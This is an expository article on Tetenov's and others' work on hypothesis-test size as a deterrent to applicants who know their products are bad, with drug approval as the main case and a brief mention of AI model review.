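# Fixed error rates in hypothesis testing as a deterrent to informed applicants

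## What a fixed false-approval rate is for

Hypothesis testing is a statistical method for choosing between two claims using noisy data. Regulators use it to decide which products may go on sale. For instance, a drug company runs a clinical trial, and the agency approves the drug only if a worthless drug would have been unlikely to produce results as good. By convention, "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less, so up to one in twenty of the worthless drugs that go through a trial will pass. Critics have attacked this convention for decades because the theory of testing gives no reason to choose 5%, or for the regulator to fix this rate at all.

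Since about 2012, work in economics and statistics has offered a new defense of the fixed rate, which is that it deters companies from seeking approval for products they know are bad. Companies often know more about their products than the regulator does, and they have to pay for the trial. If a bad product has a small enough chance of being approved, a company that knows its product is bad expects to lose money on the trial and does not apply. Drug approval is the standard case. By 2026 the argument was also relevant to AI regulation, where a developer may know things about its model that an outside reviewer does not.

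### A trial that costs $10 million

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Some companies have an effective drug and others an ineffective one. Each company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not. A company that wants approval pays $10 million for a trial. An ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing the regulator's test, and an effective drug has an 80% chance.

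In this example, the null hypothesis is "the drug is ineffective", the claim that the data have to overturn before the regulator approves. A company whose drug fails the requirement is a null applicant. Approving an ineffective drug is a type I error, or false approval; refusing an effective one is a type II error. The size of the test is the highest probability with which it approves a product that fails the requirement, here 5%. If bad products differ in their chances of approval, the size is the approval probability of the one with the best chance. Power is the probability that the test approves a given good product, here 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of a type II error. Private information is what the company knows about its drug and the regulator does not. The $10 million is a sunk cost, since the company spends it before any results come in and gets none of it back after a refusal.

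Now suppose that approval is worth $100 million to the company. A null applicant can expect, in millions of dollars,

0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5.

It loses $5 million on average and stays away, so every drug that the regulator approves is effective. If approval is worth $1 billion instead, the same sum gives

0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = +40,

and the null applicant applies. Companies with effective drugs apply in both cases, with expected profits of $70 million and $790 million.

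The damage done by null applicants depends on their number. Bates and colleagues suppose 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. If 2,000 companies with ineffective drugs and 100 with effective drugs all run trials, the test approves 100 of the ineffective drugs and 80 of the effective ones. Of the 180 approved drugs, 100, or 56%, do not work.

A regulator who knew these proportions would give a drug about a 5% chance of being effective before seeing any data (the prior) and a 44% chance, or 80 in 180, after it passed the test (the posterior). People often confuse the size of a test with the share of false approvals. Size is the fraction of ineffective drugs that pass, here 5%, while the share of false approvals is the fraction of passing drugs that are ineffective, here 56%. That share depends on which companies apply. When approval is worth only $100 million, the same test and the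 same pool of 2,100 companies produce no false approvals, because the 2,000 companies with ineffective drugs don't apply.

In the billion-dollar case, the regulator can again deter applicants with ineffective drugs by tightening the test. If an ineffective drug passes with probability 0.5%, its maker expects 0.005 × 1,000 − 10 = −5 million dollars from applying and stays away. Bates and colleagues don't specify the stricter test's power, but if the trial stays the same and its estimate follows a normal distribution, power drops from 80% to about 46%. Applicants with effective drugs still find it very profitable to apply at these stakes, but more than half of them are now refused.

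The example is deliberately crude. It assumes that companies are certain about their own drugs and care only about expected profit, and that the regulator can choose any test size. But it shows a use for a capped error rate that has nothing to do with interpreting the data correctly. This was worth pointing out because the usual defences of the cap had fared badly.

### Capping one error before looking at the other

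Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set out the classical criterion in 1933. Among the tests whose size is at most a chosen level α, the statistician picks the one with the most power. Where better results always point towards a better product, the rule is to approve a product if its estimated effect exceeds a threshold, set so that a product with exactly zero effect is approved with probability α. For a normally distributed estimate and a 5% level, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above zero.

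Economists call this kind of ranking lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters tie. Size comes first here, so no gain in power justifies exceeding the cap.

Neyman thought the cap should vary with the case. Viviano (2024), in *Tutorial*, a set of lecture slides on the economics of testing, quotes a 1935 paper in which Neyman and Iwaszkiewicz report practical cases where a 1% level had proved too stringent. They leave the choice of level to the experimenter, who should bear in mind that fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other. The choice later became a convention. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, writes that researchers set the type I error at 5% and choose a sample size that leaves a type II error of 10 to 20%, although the theory of testing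 provides no basis for either number or the gap between them. He also objects that the convention ignores how much patients lose when an error occurs, so it treats a 5% chance of approving something slightly inferior the same as a 5% chance of approving something deadly.

Manski would replace testing with statistical decision theory, the framework that Abraham Wald began to build in 1939. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) recounts that Wald himself noted that Neyman–Pearson tests fit inside this framework once they are restated in terms of losses. So the natural way to defend a 5% test is to look for sensible losses that lead to it.

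### Games against nature

Wald in 1950 and Leonard Savage in 1954 analyzed statistical decisions as games against "nature", a figure of speech for whatever settles the facts. In the approval case, nature picks θ, the net effect of the new product compared with the status quo. Chance then produces data whose distribution depends on θ. The regulator sees the data but not θ, and approves or refuses the product according to a decision rule.

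The expected loss of a rule depends on θ, and no rule has the lowest loss at every value of θ. For example, approving everything is perfect when θ is positive and terrible when it is negative. Since the regulator doesn't know θ, there are two standard ways to choose a rule. A Bayesian puts a prior on θ and picks the rule with the lowest average loss. A regulator who doesn't trust any prior can use the minimax criterion, which means picking the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

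Minimax sounds like the right temperament for a drug agency, but it gives an absurd answer. Let approval bring society θ and refusal bring zero. The expected payoff of a rule is then

θ × (probability of approval, given θ).

If θ is negative, this is below zero whenever the probability of approval is above zero. Any real test has some chance of passing a harmful product, so its worst case is below zero. Only a rule that refuses everything has a worst case of zero. A larger trial does not help, since even a one-in-a-million chance of approving a harmful product is worse than none. This result led Manski to question the usefulness of minimax in 2004, as Tetenov notes in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), which turned the puzzle into a deterrence argument.

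The usual fix is to count missed opportunities. Regret is the gap between what the regulator's decision achieves and what the best decision would have achieved if the regulator had known θ. Refusing a good product now carries a loss of θ, so a regulator who refuses everything can have large regret. Minimax regret picks the rule whose largest expected regret is smallest.

Suppose the trial yields a normally distributed estimate of θ, with everything measured in standard errors. Mistakes are likely but hardly matter when the true effect is near zero, and they matter a lot but are unlikely when it is large, so expected regret is greatest in between. For a regulator who approves whenever the estimate is above zero, the largest expected regret is about 0.17, at true effects of roughly plus and minus 0.75. Raising the cut-off increases the largest expected regret for good products, and lowering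 it does the same for bad ones, so zero is the best cut-off. The regulator should therefore choose whatever did better in the trial, by however small a margin. This is a test of 50% size, because a product with no effect comes out ahead half the time. A Bayesian with a flat prior would use essentially the same rule, and Herbert Simon argued for much the same one in 1945.

Ordinary decision theory thus offers a size of zero or a size of about 50%. Neither looks anything like what drug agencies do.

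### What it takes to get 5%

One can still reach 5% by making false approvals count for more. The question is how much more.

In the simplest version every false approval costs K points and every wrongful refusal costs 1, whatever the size of the effect. With size α, the worst expected loss from false approvals is K × α. The worst expected loss from wrongful refusals comes from products that only just meet the requirement. They look almost exactly like products that only just fail it, so the test approves them with probability barely above α and refuses them with probability close to 1 − α. Minimax balances the two:

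K × α = 1 − α, so α = 1 / (K + 1).

To defend a 5% test this way, a regulator has to hold that approving any bad product is 19 times as bad as refusing any good one (K = 19).

That version has the defect Manski criticizes, because it penalizes approval of a barely inferior product as heavily as approval of a gravely inferior one. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, instead uses regret, which weights errors in proportion to the effect at stake, and multiplies the regret from false approvals by K. This loss is more sensible, but it needs a much larger ratio than the earlier version does.

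| Size of the test | Ratio if all errors count alike | Ratio if errors count by magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 34% | about 2 | 3 |
| 5% | 19 | 102 |
| 1% | 99 | 970 |

In the normal example, with the cut-off at 1.645 standard errors, the largest expected regret is about 0.84 from refusing good products and about 0.008 from approving bad ones. The second figure is so small because the bad products with a fair chance of passing have effects close to zero, so approving them does almost no harm. The two regrets are equal only if false approvals are given 102 times the weight of false refusals. A drug regulator using that weight would treat one year of life lost to a bad drug as equal to 102 years lost because a good one was refused.

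Some asymmetry is reasonable, because people seem to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and an agency may have its own reasons to fear a scandal more than a delay. But a moderate degree of loss aversion, say a factor of 3, supports a test of 34% size, which is far above 5%.

Tetenov's more serious complaint is that even accepting a ratio of 19 or 102 would not justify the Neyman–Pearson criterion. The ratios are worked out backwards to produce rules that match a 5% test, which doesn't explain why anyone should cap one error before considering the other. Suppose one test has 5% size and 80% power, and another has 5.1% size and 99% power. The classical criterion with a 5% cap rules out the second. For a regulator who weighs false approvals 19 to 1 against false rejections and thinks good and bad products equally likely, the first test scores 19 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 1.15 and the second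 19 × 0.051 + 0.01 = 0.98, where lower is better. This regulator would prefer the second test, as would nearly anyone else who weighed the losses.

A uniform 5% would also require type I errors to be 19 times worse than type II errors for every product. In his lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) asks whether they always are. Isakov and colleagues (2019), cited by Viviano, estimated the losses disease by disease and found that they are not. They compared the standard threshold of 2.5% (a 5% allowance split between the two directions of error) with the threshold that would minimize expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assumed no existing therapy, the better threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. These figures assume an even chance that a drug works,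 and a different prior would change them. Choosing test sizes based on losses would therefore lead to many different sizes, some far above the convention and some below it.

All of these attempts assume a game against nature, in which the mix of products that reach the regulator is the same under every rule. That seems right for a doctor choosing between two treatments, since an illness does not respond to the doctor's decision rule, and Manski's criticism of conventional tests fully applies there. It's less obviously right for an agency that waits for applications. In the $10 million example, raising the value of approval from $100 million to $1 billion didn't change the test, the drugs or the harm from each error, yet the share of false approvals rose from zero to 56%. That change came entirely from who chose to apply, which no loss ratio takes into account. In 2014 Tetenov proposed replacing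 nature with the applicant, a player who knows the product, profits from approval even when the product is bad, and has to pay for the trial. Even a regulator who thinks only of the worst case can then approve products, as long as the size of the test stays below the applicant's trial cost divided by its gain from approval.

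## The deterrence argument of 2012–2016

By November 2012 Tetenov was presenting this argument in talks. It depends on all of his assumptions about the applicant. If applicants gained only from good products, they would have no reason to apply with bad ones. If they knew nothing about their products, a threat could not deter only those with bad ones. And if trials were free, a null applicant would lose nothing by trying.

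### The order of play

Tetenov's 2014 draft turns this into a game between one regulator and one applicant:

1. The regulator announces a decision rule, which says for every possible trial result whether it will approve the product.
2. The applicant learns θ, the quality of its product.
3. The applicant decides whether to spend c on a trial.
4. If it does, chance draws a result X from a distribution that depends on θ, and both players see X.
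5. The regulator applies the rule it announced.

Approval is worth b(θ) to the applicant and v(θ) to the regulator, who cares about the public. The null hypothesis covers every product with v(θ) below zero. The applicant's and regulator's interests conflict because b(θ) can be positive for these products.

| What happens | Applicant gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0 | 0 |
| Trial, then refusal | −c | 0 |
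| Trial, then approval | b(θ) − c | v(θ) |

Write A(θ) for the probability that a product of quality θ passes under the announced rule. The applicant pays c whatever happens and collects b(θ) only on approval, so a trial brings it

A(θ) × b(θ) − c

on average. It applies if this is at least zero, which means

A(θ) ≥ c / b(θ).

The deterrence level is c/b, the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. For the $10 million trial, it is 10% when approval is worth $100 million and 1% when approval is worth $1 billion, so a 5% test deterred null applicants in the first case but not in the second.

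The regulator's expected payoff from a product is v(θ) × A(θ) if its maker applies and zero otherwise. The regulator can therefore avoid all expected harm by keeping the approval probability of bad products below c/b(θ), which an ordinary test can do. In the game against nature, it could avoid all expected harm only by refusing everything.

### Any test below the deterrence level is minimax

Under Tetenov's Proposition 1, a rule is minimax if every bad product has an approval probability below c/b(θ). When approval is worth the same amount b to everyone, the condition is that the size of the test is below c/b.

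The proof first shows that no rule can have a worst case above zero for the regulator. A bad product can never bring the regulator more than zero, because approving it does harm and refusing it changes nothing. The proof then shows that a rule meeting the condition achieves this maximum. Under such a rule, null applicants expect to lose money and stay away, which gives the regulator exactly zero. Good products bring the regulator something positive if their makers apply and pass, and zero otherwise.

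The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It also never mentions how harmful a bad product is, and this answers Manski's complaint that a 5% test treats the slightly inferior and the deadly alike. If neither kind of product comes to trial, the difference in harm has no effect on the regulator's payoff. What matters is how much the applicant would earn. (The answer is only as good as the deterrence. If a company wrongly believes that its deadly drug works, it will apply, and then the size of the harm matters again.)

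The deterrence argument also makes more sense of why the classical criterion caps size before considering power. The cap determines who applies, and power then matters for the applicants who remain.

In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021) prove the converse, that a rule is minimax only if no null applicant expects to profit from it. Their model is more general and lets an applicant test several treatments at once. They allow an expected profit of zero because they assume that an indifferent applicant runs the trial only when this does the public no harm.

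### Why the size should equal the deterrence level

Proposition 1 leaves the regulator with too many choices, including a test of size 0.001% and refusing every product. To choose among them, Tetenov looks for a rule that is also admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well for every product and strictly better for some.

This step requires further assumptions. He lets θ be the product's net effect, so v(θ) = θ and zero separates good products from bad ones. He also assumes that b(θ) is continuous and never falls as θ rises, which seems reasonable for most products, since a better drug usually sells better and a very harmful one may bring lawsuits. In an example from his 2017 slides, the applicant and the regulator disagree only about products with effects between −1.75 and 0. Below that range, the applicant doesn't want approval either.

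The data have to satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio condition, which means that the better a result is, the more likely it must be under the better of two products relative to the worse one, or at least no less likely. Normal data satisfy it. If the two products have effects of 1 and −1 and the estimate has a standard error of 1, a result of 1 is about 7 times as likely under the better product, and a result of 2 is about 55 times as likely. Data with extreme outliers can violate the condition. With errors from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values fairly often, a result of 1 is 5 times as likely under the better product, but a result of 10 is only about 1.5 times as likely, because a result that good is probably an outlier whichever product produced it.

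When the condition holds, the regulator need only consider threshold rules, which approve every product whose result exceeds some cut-off. Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that for any other rule, some threshold rule approves good products at least as often and bad products no more often. This threshold rule also attracts more good applicants and fewer bad ones.

Tetenov calls the one-sided test of size c/b(0) the fully deterrent test. It is the threshold rule that approves a product with exactly zero effect with probability c/b(0). He states in Proposition 2 that this test is both minimax and admissible, and he adds that no other rule is both.

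Under the fully deterrent test, the maker of a product with zero effect just breaks even on a trial. The maker of a worse product would lose money, because the product is less likely to pass and is worth no more to its maker. A trial of a better product is profitable, since the product is more likely to pass and is worth at least as much. Makers therefore bring every good product to trial and no bad ones.

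If the regulator makes the test stricter than the fully deterrent test, it gains nothing on bad products, because their makers were already not applying. But the makers of slightly good products now stop applying too, and every other good product has a smaller chance of approval. The stricter test is still minimax, but it is inadmissible because the fully deterrent test does better.

If the regulator loosens the test, a product with zero effect becomes strictly profitable to test. Approval probabilities change smoothly with the effect θ, so some products with effects just below zero become profitable too. Their makers apply and some win approval, so the regulator's worst case falls below zero and the looser test is not minimax.

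To set the size, the regulator needs only one value of the benefit function, b(0), which is what approval would be worth to the maker of a product with no effect. It does not need to know how much a blockbuster or a dangerous product would earn.

### Two trials and two cut-offs

Let the estimate be normal, with everything measured in standard errors. The cut-off is the point that a product with zero effect exceeds with probability c/b:

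cut-off = Φ⁻¹(1 − c/b),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve. (The 2014 draft prints the formula without the "1 −", a slip that would put the cut-off below zero. Viviano and colleagues give the correct version.)

Suppose approval is worth $100 million. If a trial costs $5 million, the deterrence level is 5% and the cut-off is 1.645. If it costs $15 million, the level is 15% and the cut-off falls to 1.036. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) estimated a level close to 15% for an average late-stage drug trial.

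| True effect, in standard errors | Approval, 5% test | Expected profit, $5m trial | Approval, 15% test | Expected profit, $15m trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (bad) | 0.4% | −$4.6m | 2.1% | −$12.9m |
| 0 (neutral) | 5% | 0 | 15% | 0 |
| 1 (good) | 26% | +$21m | 49% | +$34m |
| 2 (very good) | 64% | +$59m | 83% | +$68m |

Both tests keep the bad product out, but the 15% test rejects far fewer good products. It can be this lenient because its trial costs three times as much.

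If the regulator mismatches the test and the trial, using the 5% test when the trial costs $15 million, a company applies only if its product has at least a 15% chance of passing, which requires a true effect of 0.61 or more. Products with effects between 0 and 0.61 never come to trial. A product with an effect of 1 still does, but the regulator approves it 26% of the time instead of 49%. The public gets no benefit in return for losing these trials and approvals.

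If the regulator uses the 15% test when the trial costs $5 million, companies apply with products whose effects are as low as −0.61. A product with an effect of −0.5 passes 6.2% of the time, so its maker expects a profit of $1.2 million. The expected harm to the public is 0.5 × 0.062, or about 0.03, and no other bad product does noticeably more harm. This loss is very small, and loosening the test to 15% raises a very good product's chance of approval from 64% to 83%. The test still fails the minimax criterion because the public's expected payoff can fall below zero.

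### Bad products never take the test

In this model, everyone who applies has a good product. The regulator can infer this from the application before it looks at any data, but under the 5% test it still refuses the product with an effect of 1 about three times out of four. This makes no sense as a way of learning about products. Tetenov accepts this and says that the procedure aims to make applicants act on what they already know, not to infer the truth from the data. The regulator has to refuse some good products to keep the bad ones away.

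In 2013 Manski made a deterrence argument for randomized approval. An agency that controls the chance of approval also influences who finds it worthwhile to apply. As Tetenov points out, Manski's probabilities depend on characteristics that anyone can observe, not on trial results. Applicants who look alike therefore have the same chance of approval. Suppose the regulator charges each applicant $5 million and approves 5% of them at random. Null applicants expect no profit, but applicants with excellent products don't either, and the regulator refuses 95% of both. With a trial, the very good product has a 64% chance of approval. Trial data therefore matter because they lower the risk of refusal for applicants with better products.

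Tetenov also describes a case in which the regulator doesn't need the data. Suppose applicants are certain about their products and can spend as much on a trial as they like, and approval is worth $80 million for a bad product, $100 million for a neutral one and $120 million for a good one. The regulator could announce that it will approve anyone who spends $100 million on a trial, whatever the results. Every applicant with a good product would win approval and gain $20 million, while an applicant with a bad product would lose $20 million. This rule is better than the statistical test by the regulator's own criterion, but it wastes $100 million for every good product, and a regulator who counted that waste might well prefer the test.

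The example is extreme, but the same principle applies to ordinary trials. If the gain from approval stays the same, doubling the cost of a trial doubles the largest test size that still deters. Part of the extra cost may come from enrolling more patients, so Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cut-off should depend on sample size. A bigger trial can有 a more lenient cut-off because the applicant has more money at stake, which is itself a stronger deterrent. A statistician who thinks of the cut-off as a standard of proof would see no reason for this leniency.

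### How many bad products are waiting?

The two propositions hold whether bad products are common or rare. The prevalence of bad products matters in explaining why a regulator should care so much about the worst case.

Tetenov argues that good ideas are scarce and bad ones are "almost unbounded". Anyone could come up with thousands of reforms to improve pupils' test scores, he writes, and know that they are worthless. If testing them were profitable on average, people would keep proposing them, and chance alone would get some adopted. His slides quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who called useful combinations of ideas "an infinitely small minority".

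When the trial costs $5 million, using the 15% test gains the public about 0.39 on each product with an effect of 2 (the effect times the extra 19 percentage points of approval) and loses at most about 0.03 on each bad product. The looser test therefore does worse overall only if there are more than about 12 bad applicants for each very good one. Products with effects below −0.61 don't affect this ratio, because their makers still don't apply. Worthless ideas probably cluster between −0.61 and zero. An educational reform that achieves nothing and costs a little, for example, has an effect just below zero. If there are thousands of such reforms for every one that works, Tetenov's pessimism is justified. A regulator willing to put a prior on the mix of applicants would weigh these gains and losses and choose a somewhat looser test.

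For drugs the evidence is less clear. Tetenov reproduces figures from the American pharmaceutical industry's trade association, which reported in 2013 that companies win one approval for every 5,000 to 10,000 compounds that enter development, and that 16% of medicines reaching clinical trials win approval. These figures show that good drugs are rare, but not that companies would take drugs they know to be bad into trials if the test were looser. Companies drop nearly all of the compounds before testing them on people, perhaps because the approval standard deters them or perhaps because they have no interest in selling useless drugs. Many makers of the 84% that fail after reaching trials probably hoped that their drugs would work. If so, those failures are evidence of uncertainty, which the basic model rules out.

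Discovery and preclinical work also take three to six years, according to the same industry figures. A company that set out to exploit a lenient test would have to pay for that work as well as the trial, so its cost of entry would be above c. A company that developed a drug in good faith and then learned that it doesn't work has already paid for that work, so its only remaining cost is c. The supply of such drugs could be large, but it is limited by the number of failed development programs. "Almost unbounded" therefore seems too strong for drugs, though it seems right for ideas that cost nothing to invent and look plausible enough to test.

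Tetenov acknowledges that data from the existing system can't settle the question. If the current standard works, the applicants it deters never appear in the records. He admits that an unlimited supply of applicants "may seem far-fetched". He also shows that a regulator with a prior approaches the same test as it becomes more pessimistic about potential applicants.

### What the argument requires

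The regulator has to know each applicant's cost, c, and gain, b(0). If it underestimates c/b, it still keeps null applicants out but loses some good products, as with the 5% test for the $15 million trial, while overestimating c/b lets bad products in. To deter all null applicants with a single test when their costs and gains differ, the regulator has to use the lowest c/b among them, which makes the test too strict for everyone else.

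The deterrence argument requires the applicant to show the regulator the real results and prove that it spent c to get them. The applicant also can't be allowed to choose which results to report. Suppose a trial measures five independent outcomes and the company may present whichever looks best. A useless drug then passes a nominal 5% test with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, well above a deterrence level of 15%. Viviano and colleagues exclude this by assuming that applicants specify their experiments in advance. They point to American rules that require companies to register clinical trials begun after September 2007 and state the treatment, primary outcomes, planned enrollment and design. Tetenov notes that repeating whole trials doesn't help an applicant with a useless drug, because it pays for each trial before seeing the result. If one trial loses money on average, repeated trials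 do too.

Tetenov's applicants care only about expected profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) allows for applicants who dislike risk, and cites evidence that most companies do. These applicants weigh the satisfaction they would lose if refused against the satisfaction they would gain if approved, and a given sum matters more to them when they have little. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $200 million, so that c/b is 5%. If a company has $20 million and values money logarithmically (each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it), its deterrence level is about 23%. For a company with $1 billion, it is 5.5%, close to the risk-neutral figure. Risk aversion therefore makes a test of size c/b safer than it needs to be for small companies, but it also keeps away some small companies with good products,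 because they too need about a 23% chance of approval before they will apply.

An applicant who likes risk is harder to deter. Suppose the company with $20 million values money by its square, so that each extra dollar is worth more to it than the last. Its deterrence level drops to 0.7%, so a 5% test won't deter it. A firm that gambles with its creditors' money may behave similarly, because it doesn't bear the whole loss if the trial fails.

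The threat of rejection deters applicants only if they expect the regulator to carry it out. Once an applicant has paid for its trial, the threat can no longer deter it, and refusing the product helps nobody. In the basic model the regulator even knows that the product is good, so it has every reason to approve after a mediocre result. But a null applicant who can count on approval after a $5 million trial expects a profit of $95 million. Tetenov avoids this problem by assuming that the regulator binds itself to the rule before anyone applies. His game is played once, so the regulator has no reputation to protect, and nothing in the model makes it keep its word. He suggests that a regulator could use a publicly known rule systematically, and then it wouldn't need to deal with applicants until they arrived with their data.

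## Regulators with prior beliefs and applicants in doubt

The fully deterrent test suits a regulator that does not want to guess how many potential applicants have bad products. Tetenov also considers what a regulator should do if it has a prior over the quality of every product whose maker might apply. He still assumes that applicants know the quality of their own products and that the regulator follows the rule it announced.

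### Why a prior loosens the test

According to Tetenov's Proposition 3, this regulator always chooses a lower cut-off than the fully deterrent one, as long as it thinks that some good products exist. Write θ̄(T) for the worst product whose maker still applies when the cut-off is T. The regulator's expected payoff is

V(T) = ∫ θ × A(θ) dQ(θ), taken over all θ above θ̄(T),

where A(θ) is the chance of approval at that cut-off and Q is the prior. Lowering the cut-off brings in new applicants and raises the chance of approval for everyone who applies. At the fully deterrent cut-off, θ̄ is exactly zero, so the next maker to come in has a product that neither helps nor harms anyone. The effect of new entry on V is therefore zero at that point. The other effect is strictly positive, because everyone already applying has a good product. A small enough loosening must help.

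For the $5 million trial with approval worth $100 million, lowering the cut-off from 1.645 to 1.545 leads makers of products with effects between −0.1 and 0 to apply. None of these products does more than 0.005 of expected harm. The expected benefit from a product with an effect of 1 rises by 0.033, because its chance of approval rises from 26% to 29.3%. Halving the step would halve this gain but cut the total harm to about a quarter, because half as many bad products would apply and each would do about half as much harm.

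The regulator's best cut-off depends on its prior. By Proposition 4, it converges to the fully deterrent cut-off as the assumed share of bad products approaches one. Any given looser cut-off lets in some products with effects just below zero. These do a fixed amount of harm per bad product in the pool, while the benefit from good products can't exceed their average effect. If bad products are common enough, the harm outweighs the benefit and the expected payoff is negative. The fully deterrent test always has a positive payoff, so a sufficiently pessimistic regulator prefers it to that looser cut-off.

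The table illustrates how fast this happens, using a hypothetical example that is not from any of the papers. In the example, every good product has an effect of 1, the effects of bad products are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the deterrence level is 5%.

| Bad products per good one | Best size, allowing for who applies | Best size if everyone applied regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 17% |
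| 15 | 10% | 8% |
| 35 | 7% | 2.3% |
| 70 | 6% | 0.7% |
| 670 | 5.1% | 0.003% |

The last column gives the ordinary Bayesian answer in a game against nature. In his slides, Tetenov warns against using it here because it leaves out self-selection. A pessimistic regulator who ignores the rule's effect on who applies refuses nearly everyone, but one who accounts for it does not lower the error rate below 5%.

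The convergence is slow, though. With 15 bad products for each good one, the 5% test gives the public about a fifth less than the best test. With 70, the shortfall is about a twentieth. So the fully deterrent test is a good approximation only for a very pessimistic regulator. Tetenov suggests that pessimism might grow over time because further improvements may be harder to find once the good ideas are in use.

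Proposition 4 also requires some bad products to have effects just below zero. If every bad product had an effect of −1, a cut-off of 0.645 would keep them all out, and the test would approve a neutral product 26% of the time. Even a very pessimistic regulator would then have no reason to use a 5% test. The condition seems reasonable for Tetenov's worthless reforms, which achieve nothing and cost a little, so their effects lie just below zero. It's harder to say whether it is reasonable for drugs with serious side effects.

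### If the regulator decides after seeing the results

All of this relies on the regulator committing to refuse products that fail the trial. A regulator who knows that only good products come to trial is tempted to approve even those that fail. But once null applicants expect this and apply, the regulator has a reason to refuse failed products again, so without commitment neither always approving them nor always refusing them can last.

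A two-type example, again with illustrative numbers, shows where this settles. A bad product passes the test with probability 5% and a good one with probability 80%. Approval is worth ten times the cost of the trial, so the deterrence level is 10%. The public gains 1 from each good product approved and loses 1 from each bad one. Bad products are plentiful.

If the regulator can commit to refusing every applicant whose trial fails, a null applicant expects to lose half the cost of the trial (0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5) and stays away. The regulator gets 0.80 for each good applicant.

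Without commitment, let r be the probability that the regulator approves a product that failed. Null applicants keep entering until they just break even:

0.05 + 0.95 × r = 0.10, so r ≈ 0.053.

The regulator will approve some failures and refuse others only if it is indifferent, which requires as many failed good products as failed bad ones. With x null applicants for each good applicant,

0.20 = 0.95 × x, so x ≈ 0.21.

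The regulator therefore approves about 5% of failed tests, and about one applicant in six has a bad product. This sounds like a collapse of deterrence, but it costs very little. Approving failures brings the regulator zero on average, and products that pass bring it 0.80 − 0.05 × 0.21 ≈ 0.79. The loss from being unable to commit is about 1%, and only 2.5% of approvals are false. (A regulator who could commit might do slightly better than 0.80 by promising to approve just under 5.3% of failures by lottery, which would still keep null applicants out. Measured against that rule the loss is just under 3%.)

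The loss wouldn't change if bad products were more harmful, either. If approving one did ten times as much damage, the regulator would be warier of failures, and only 0.021 null applicants would enter for each good one.

The number of null applicants doesn't depend on the cost of the trial. Doubling the cost leaves x at 0.21 and raises r to about 16%, since the regulator has to approve more failures before null applicants break even. Friedman and Wickelgren (2006), in *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence*, find the same thing in criminal law. Jurors who reason from the evidence and the crime rate are reluctant to convict when crime is very rare, so some crime always remains, whatever the penalty. Better evidence lowers the minimum amount of crime, and it also lowers the number of null applicants. A test with 95% power and the same size would cut x from 0.21 to 0.05.

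*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) had already modeled drug approval by a regulator that does not commit to a decision rule in advance. A company has a high or low private estimate of its product's quality. It can run up to two public experiments, each a success or a failure, and then pay to submit the product. The regulator accepts or rejects the product based on its beliefs at that point. It rejects a product with no successes and accepts one with two. After a single success, it often has to randomize because the average quality of the submitted products exactly equals its minimum standard. The regulator can deter companies from submitting the worst products, but not those just below the standard.

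Carpenter and Ting also find that a higher cost of submission leads to more false approvals. A company that pays more to submit is more credible, so the regulator approves more readily. In the two-type example, doubling the trial's cost likewise doubles each null applicant's chance of approval from 10% to 20%, without reducing the number of null applicants. Under commitment, a higher cost would have strengthened the deterrent.

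The 1% loss should not reassure a regulator much, because the example reduces the trial to a pass or a fail. Suppose the regulator sees the estimate instead, and good products are about 2.5 standard errors better than bad ones, the gap that produces 5% size and 80% power. With commitment, the regulator sets the cut-off so that bad products pass just under 10% of the time and good ones pass 89% of the time. Without commitment, the cut-off is the same, but 1.1 null applicants now enter for each good one, enough to make a product right at the cut-off as likely to be bad as good. The regulator's payoff drops from 0.89 to 0.78, a loss of 12%. If approval is worth 100 times the cost of the trial, about 15 null applicants enter for each good one and the loss is about a quarter.

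The example also assumes that the regulator knows how many null applicants to expect and has no reputation to protect. An agency that handles hundreds of applications might refuse a mediocre result today to discourage bad applications next year, which would bring it closer to the committed rule. An agency under public pressure to approve a particular drug might move further from that rule.

The conflict between the two rules is quite general. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* compares the standard of evidence that best shapes people's behavior in advance with posterior rules, which impose a sanction once the probability of guilt reaches 50%, 75% or 95%. The best standard depends on how harmful the act is and how many people are close to changing their minds about committing it. A posterior rule depends on how many people commit harmful and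 harmless acts in total, and not on the size of the harm. Kaplow concludes that a posterior rule is optimal only by chance. He mainly discusses courts, but he lists product launches among the other settings that require a burden of proof.

Commitment can also be partial or take other forms. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, compare approval systems in which the applicant and the evaluator have different powers to commit, and find that giving the applicant authority is best for society when information is expensive enough. As Tetenov notes, both sides in an early draft of the paper start with the same beliefs about the product, so there are no null applicants with private knowledge to deter. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study when a regulator should commit to not reviewing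 an approval later, given that experience reveals new information but reversing the decision is costly.

### Applicants who aren't sure

So far the applicant has known exactly how good its product is. A company starting a late-stage trial usually doesn't, and an AI developer may be unsure how its model will behave after release. In the second half of his 2014 draft, Tetenov gives the applicant a private prior π over θ. The regulator doesn't know π and has no prior about it, but would accept π as reasonable if shown it. In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023) also start with a private prior and derive bounds on the share of false approvals from it.

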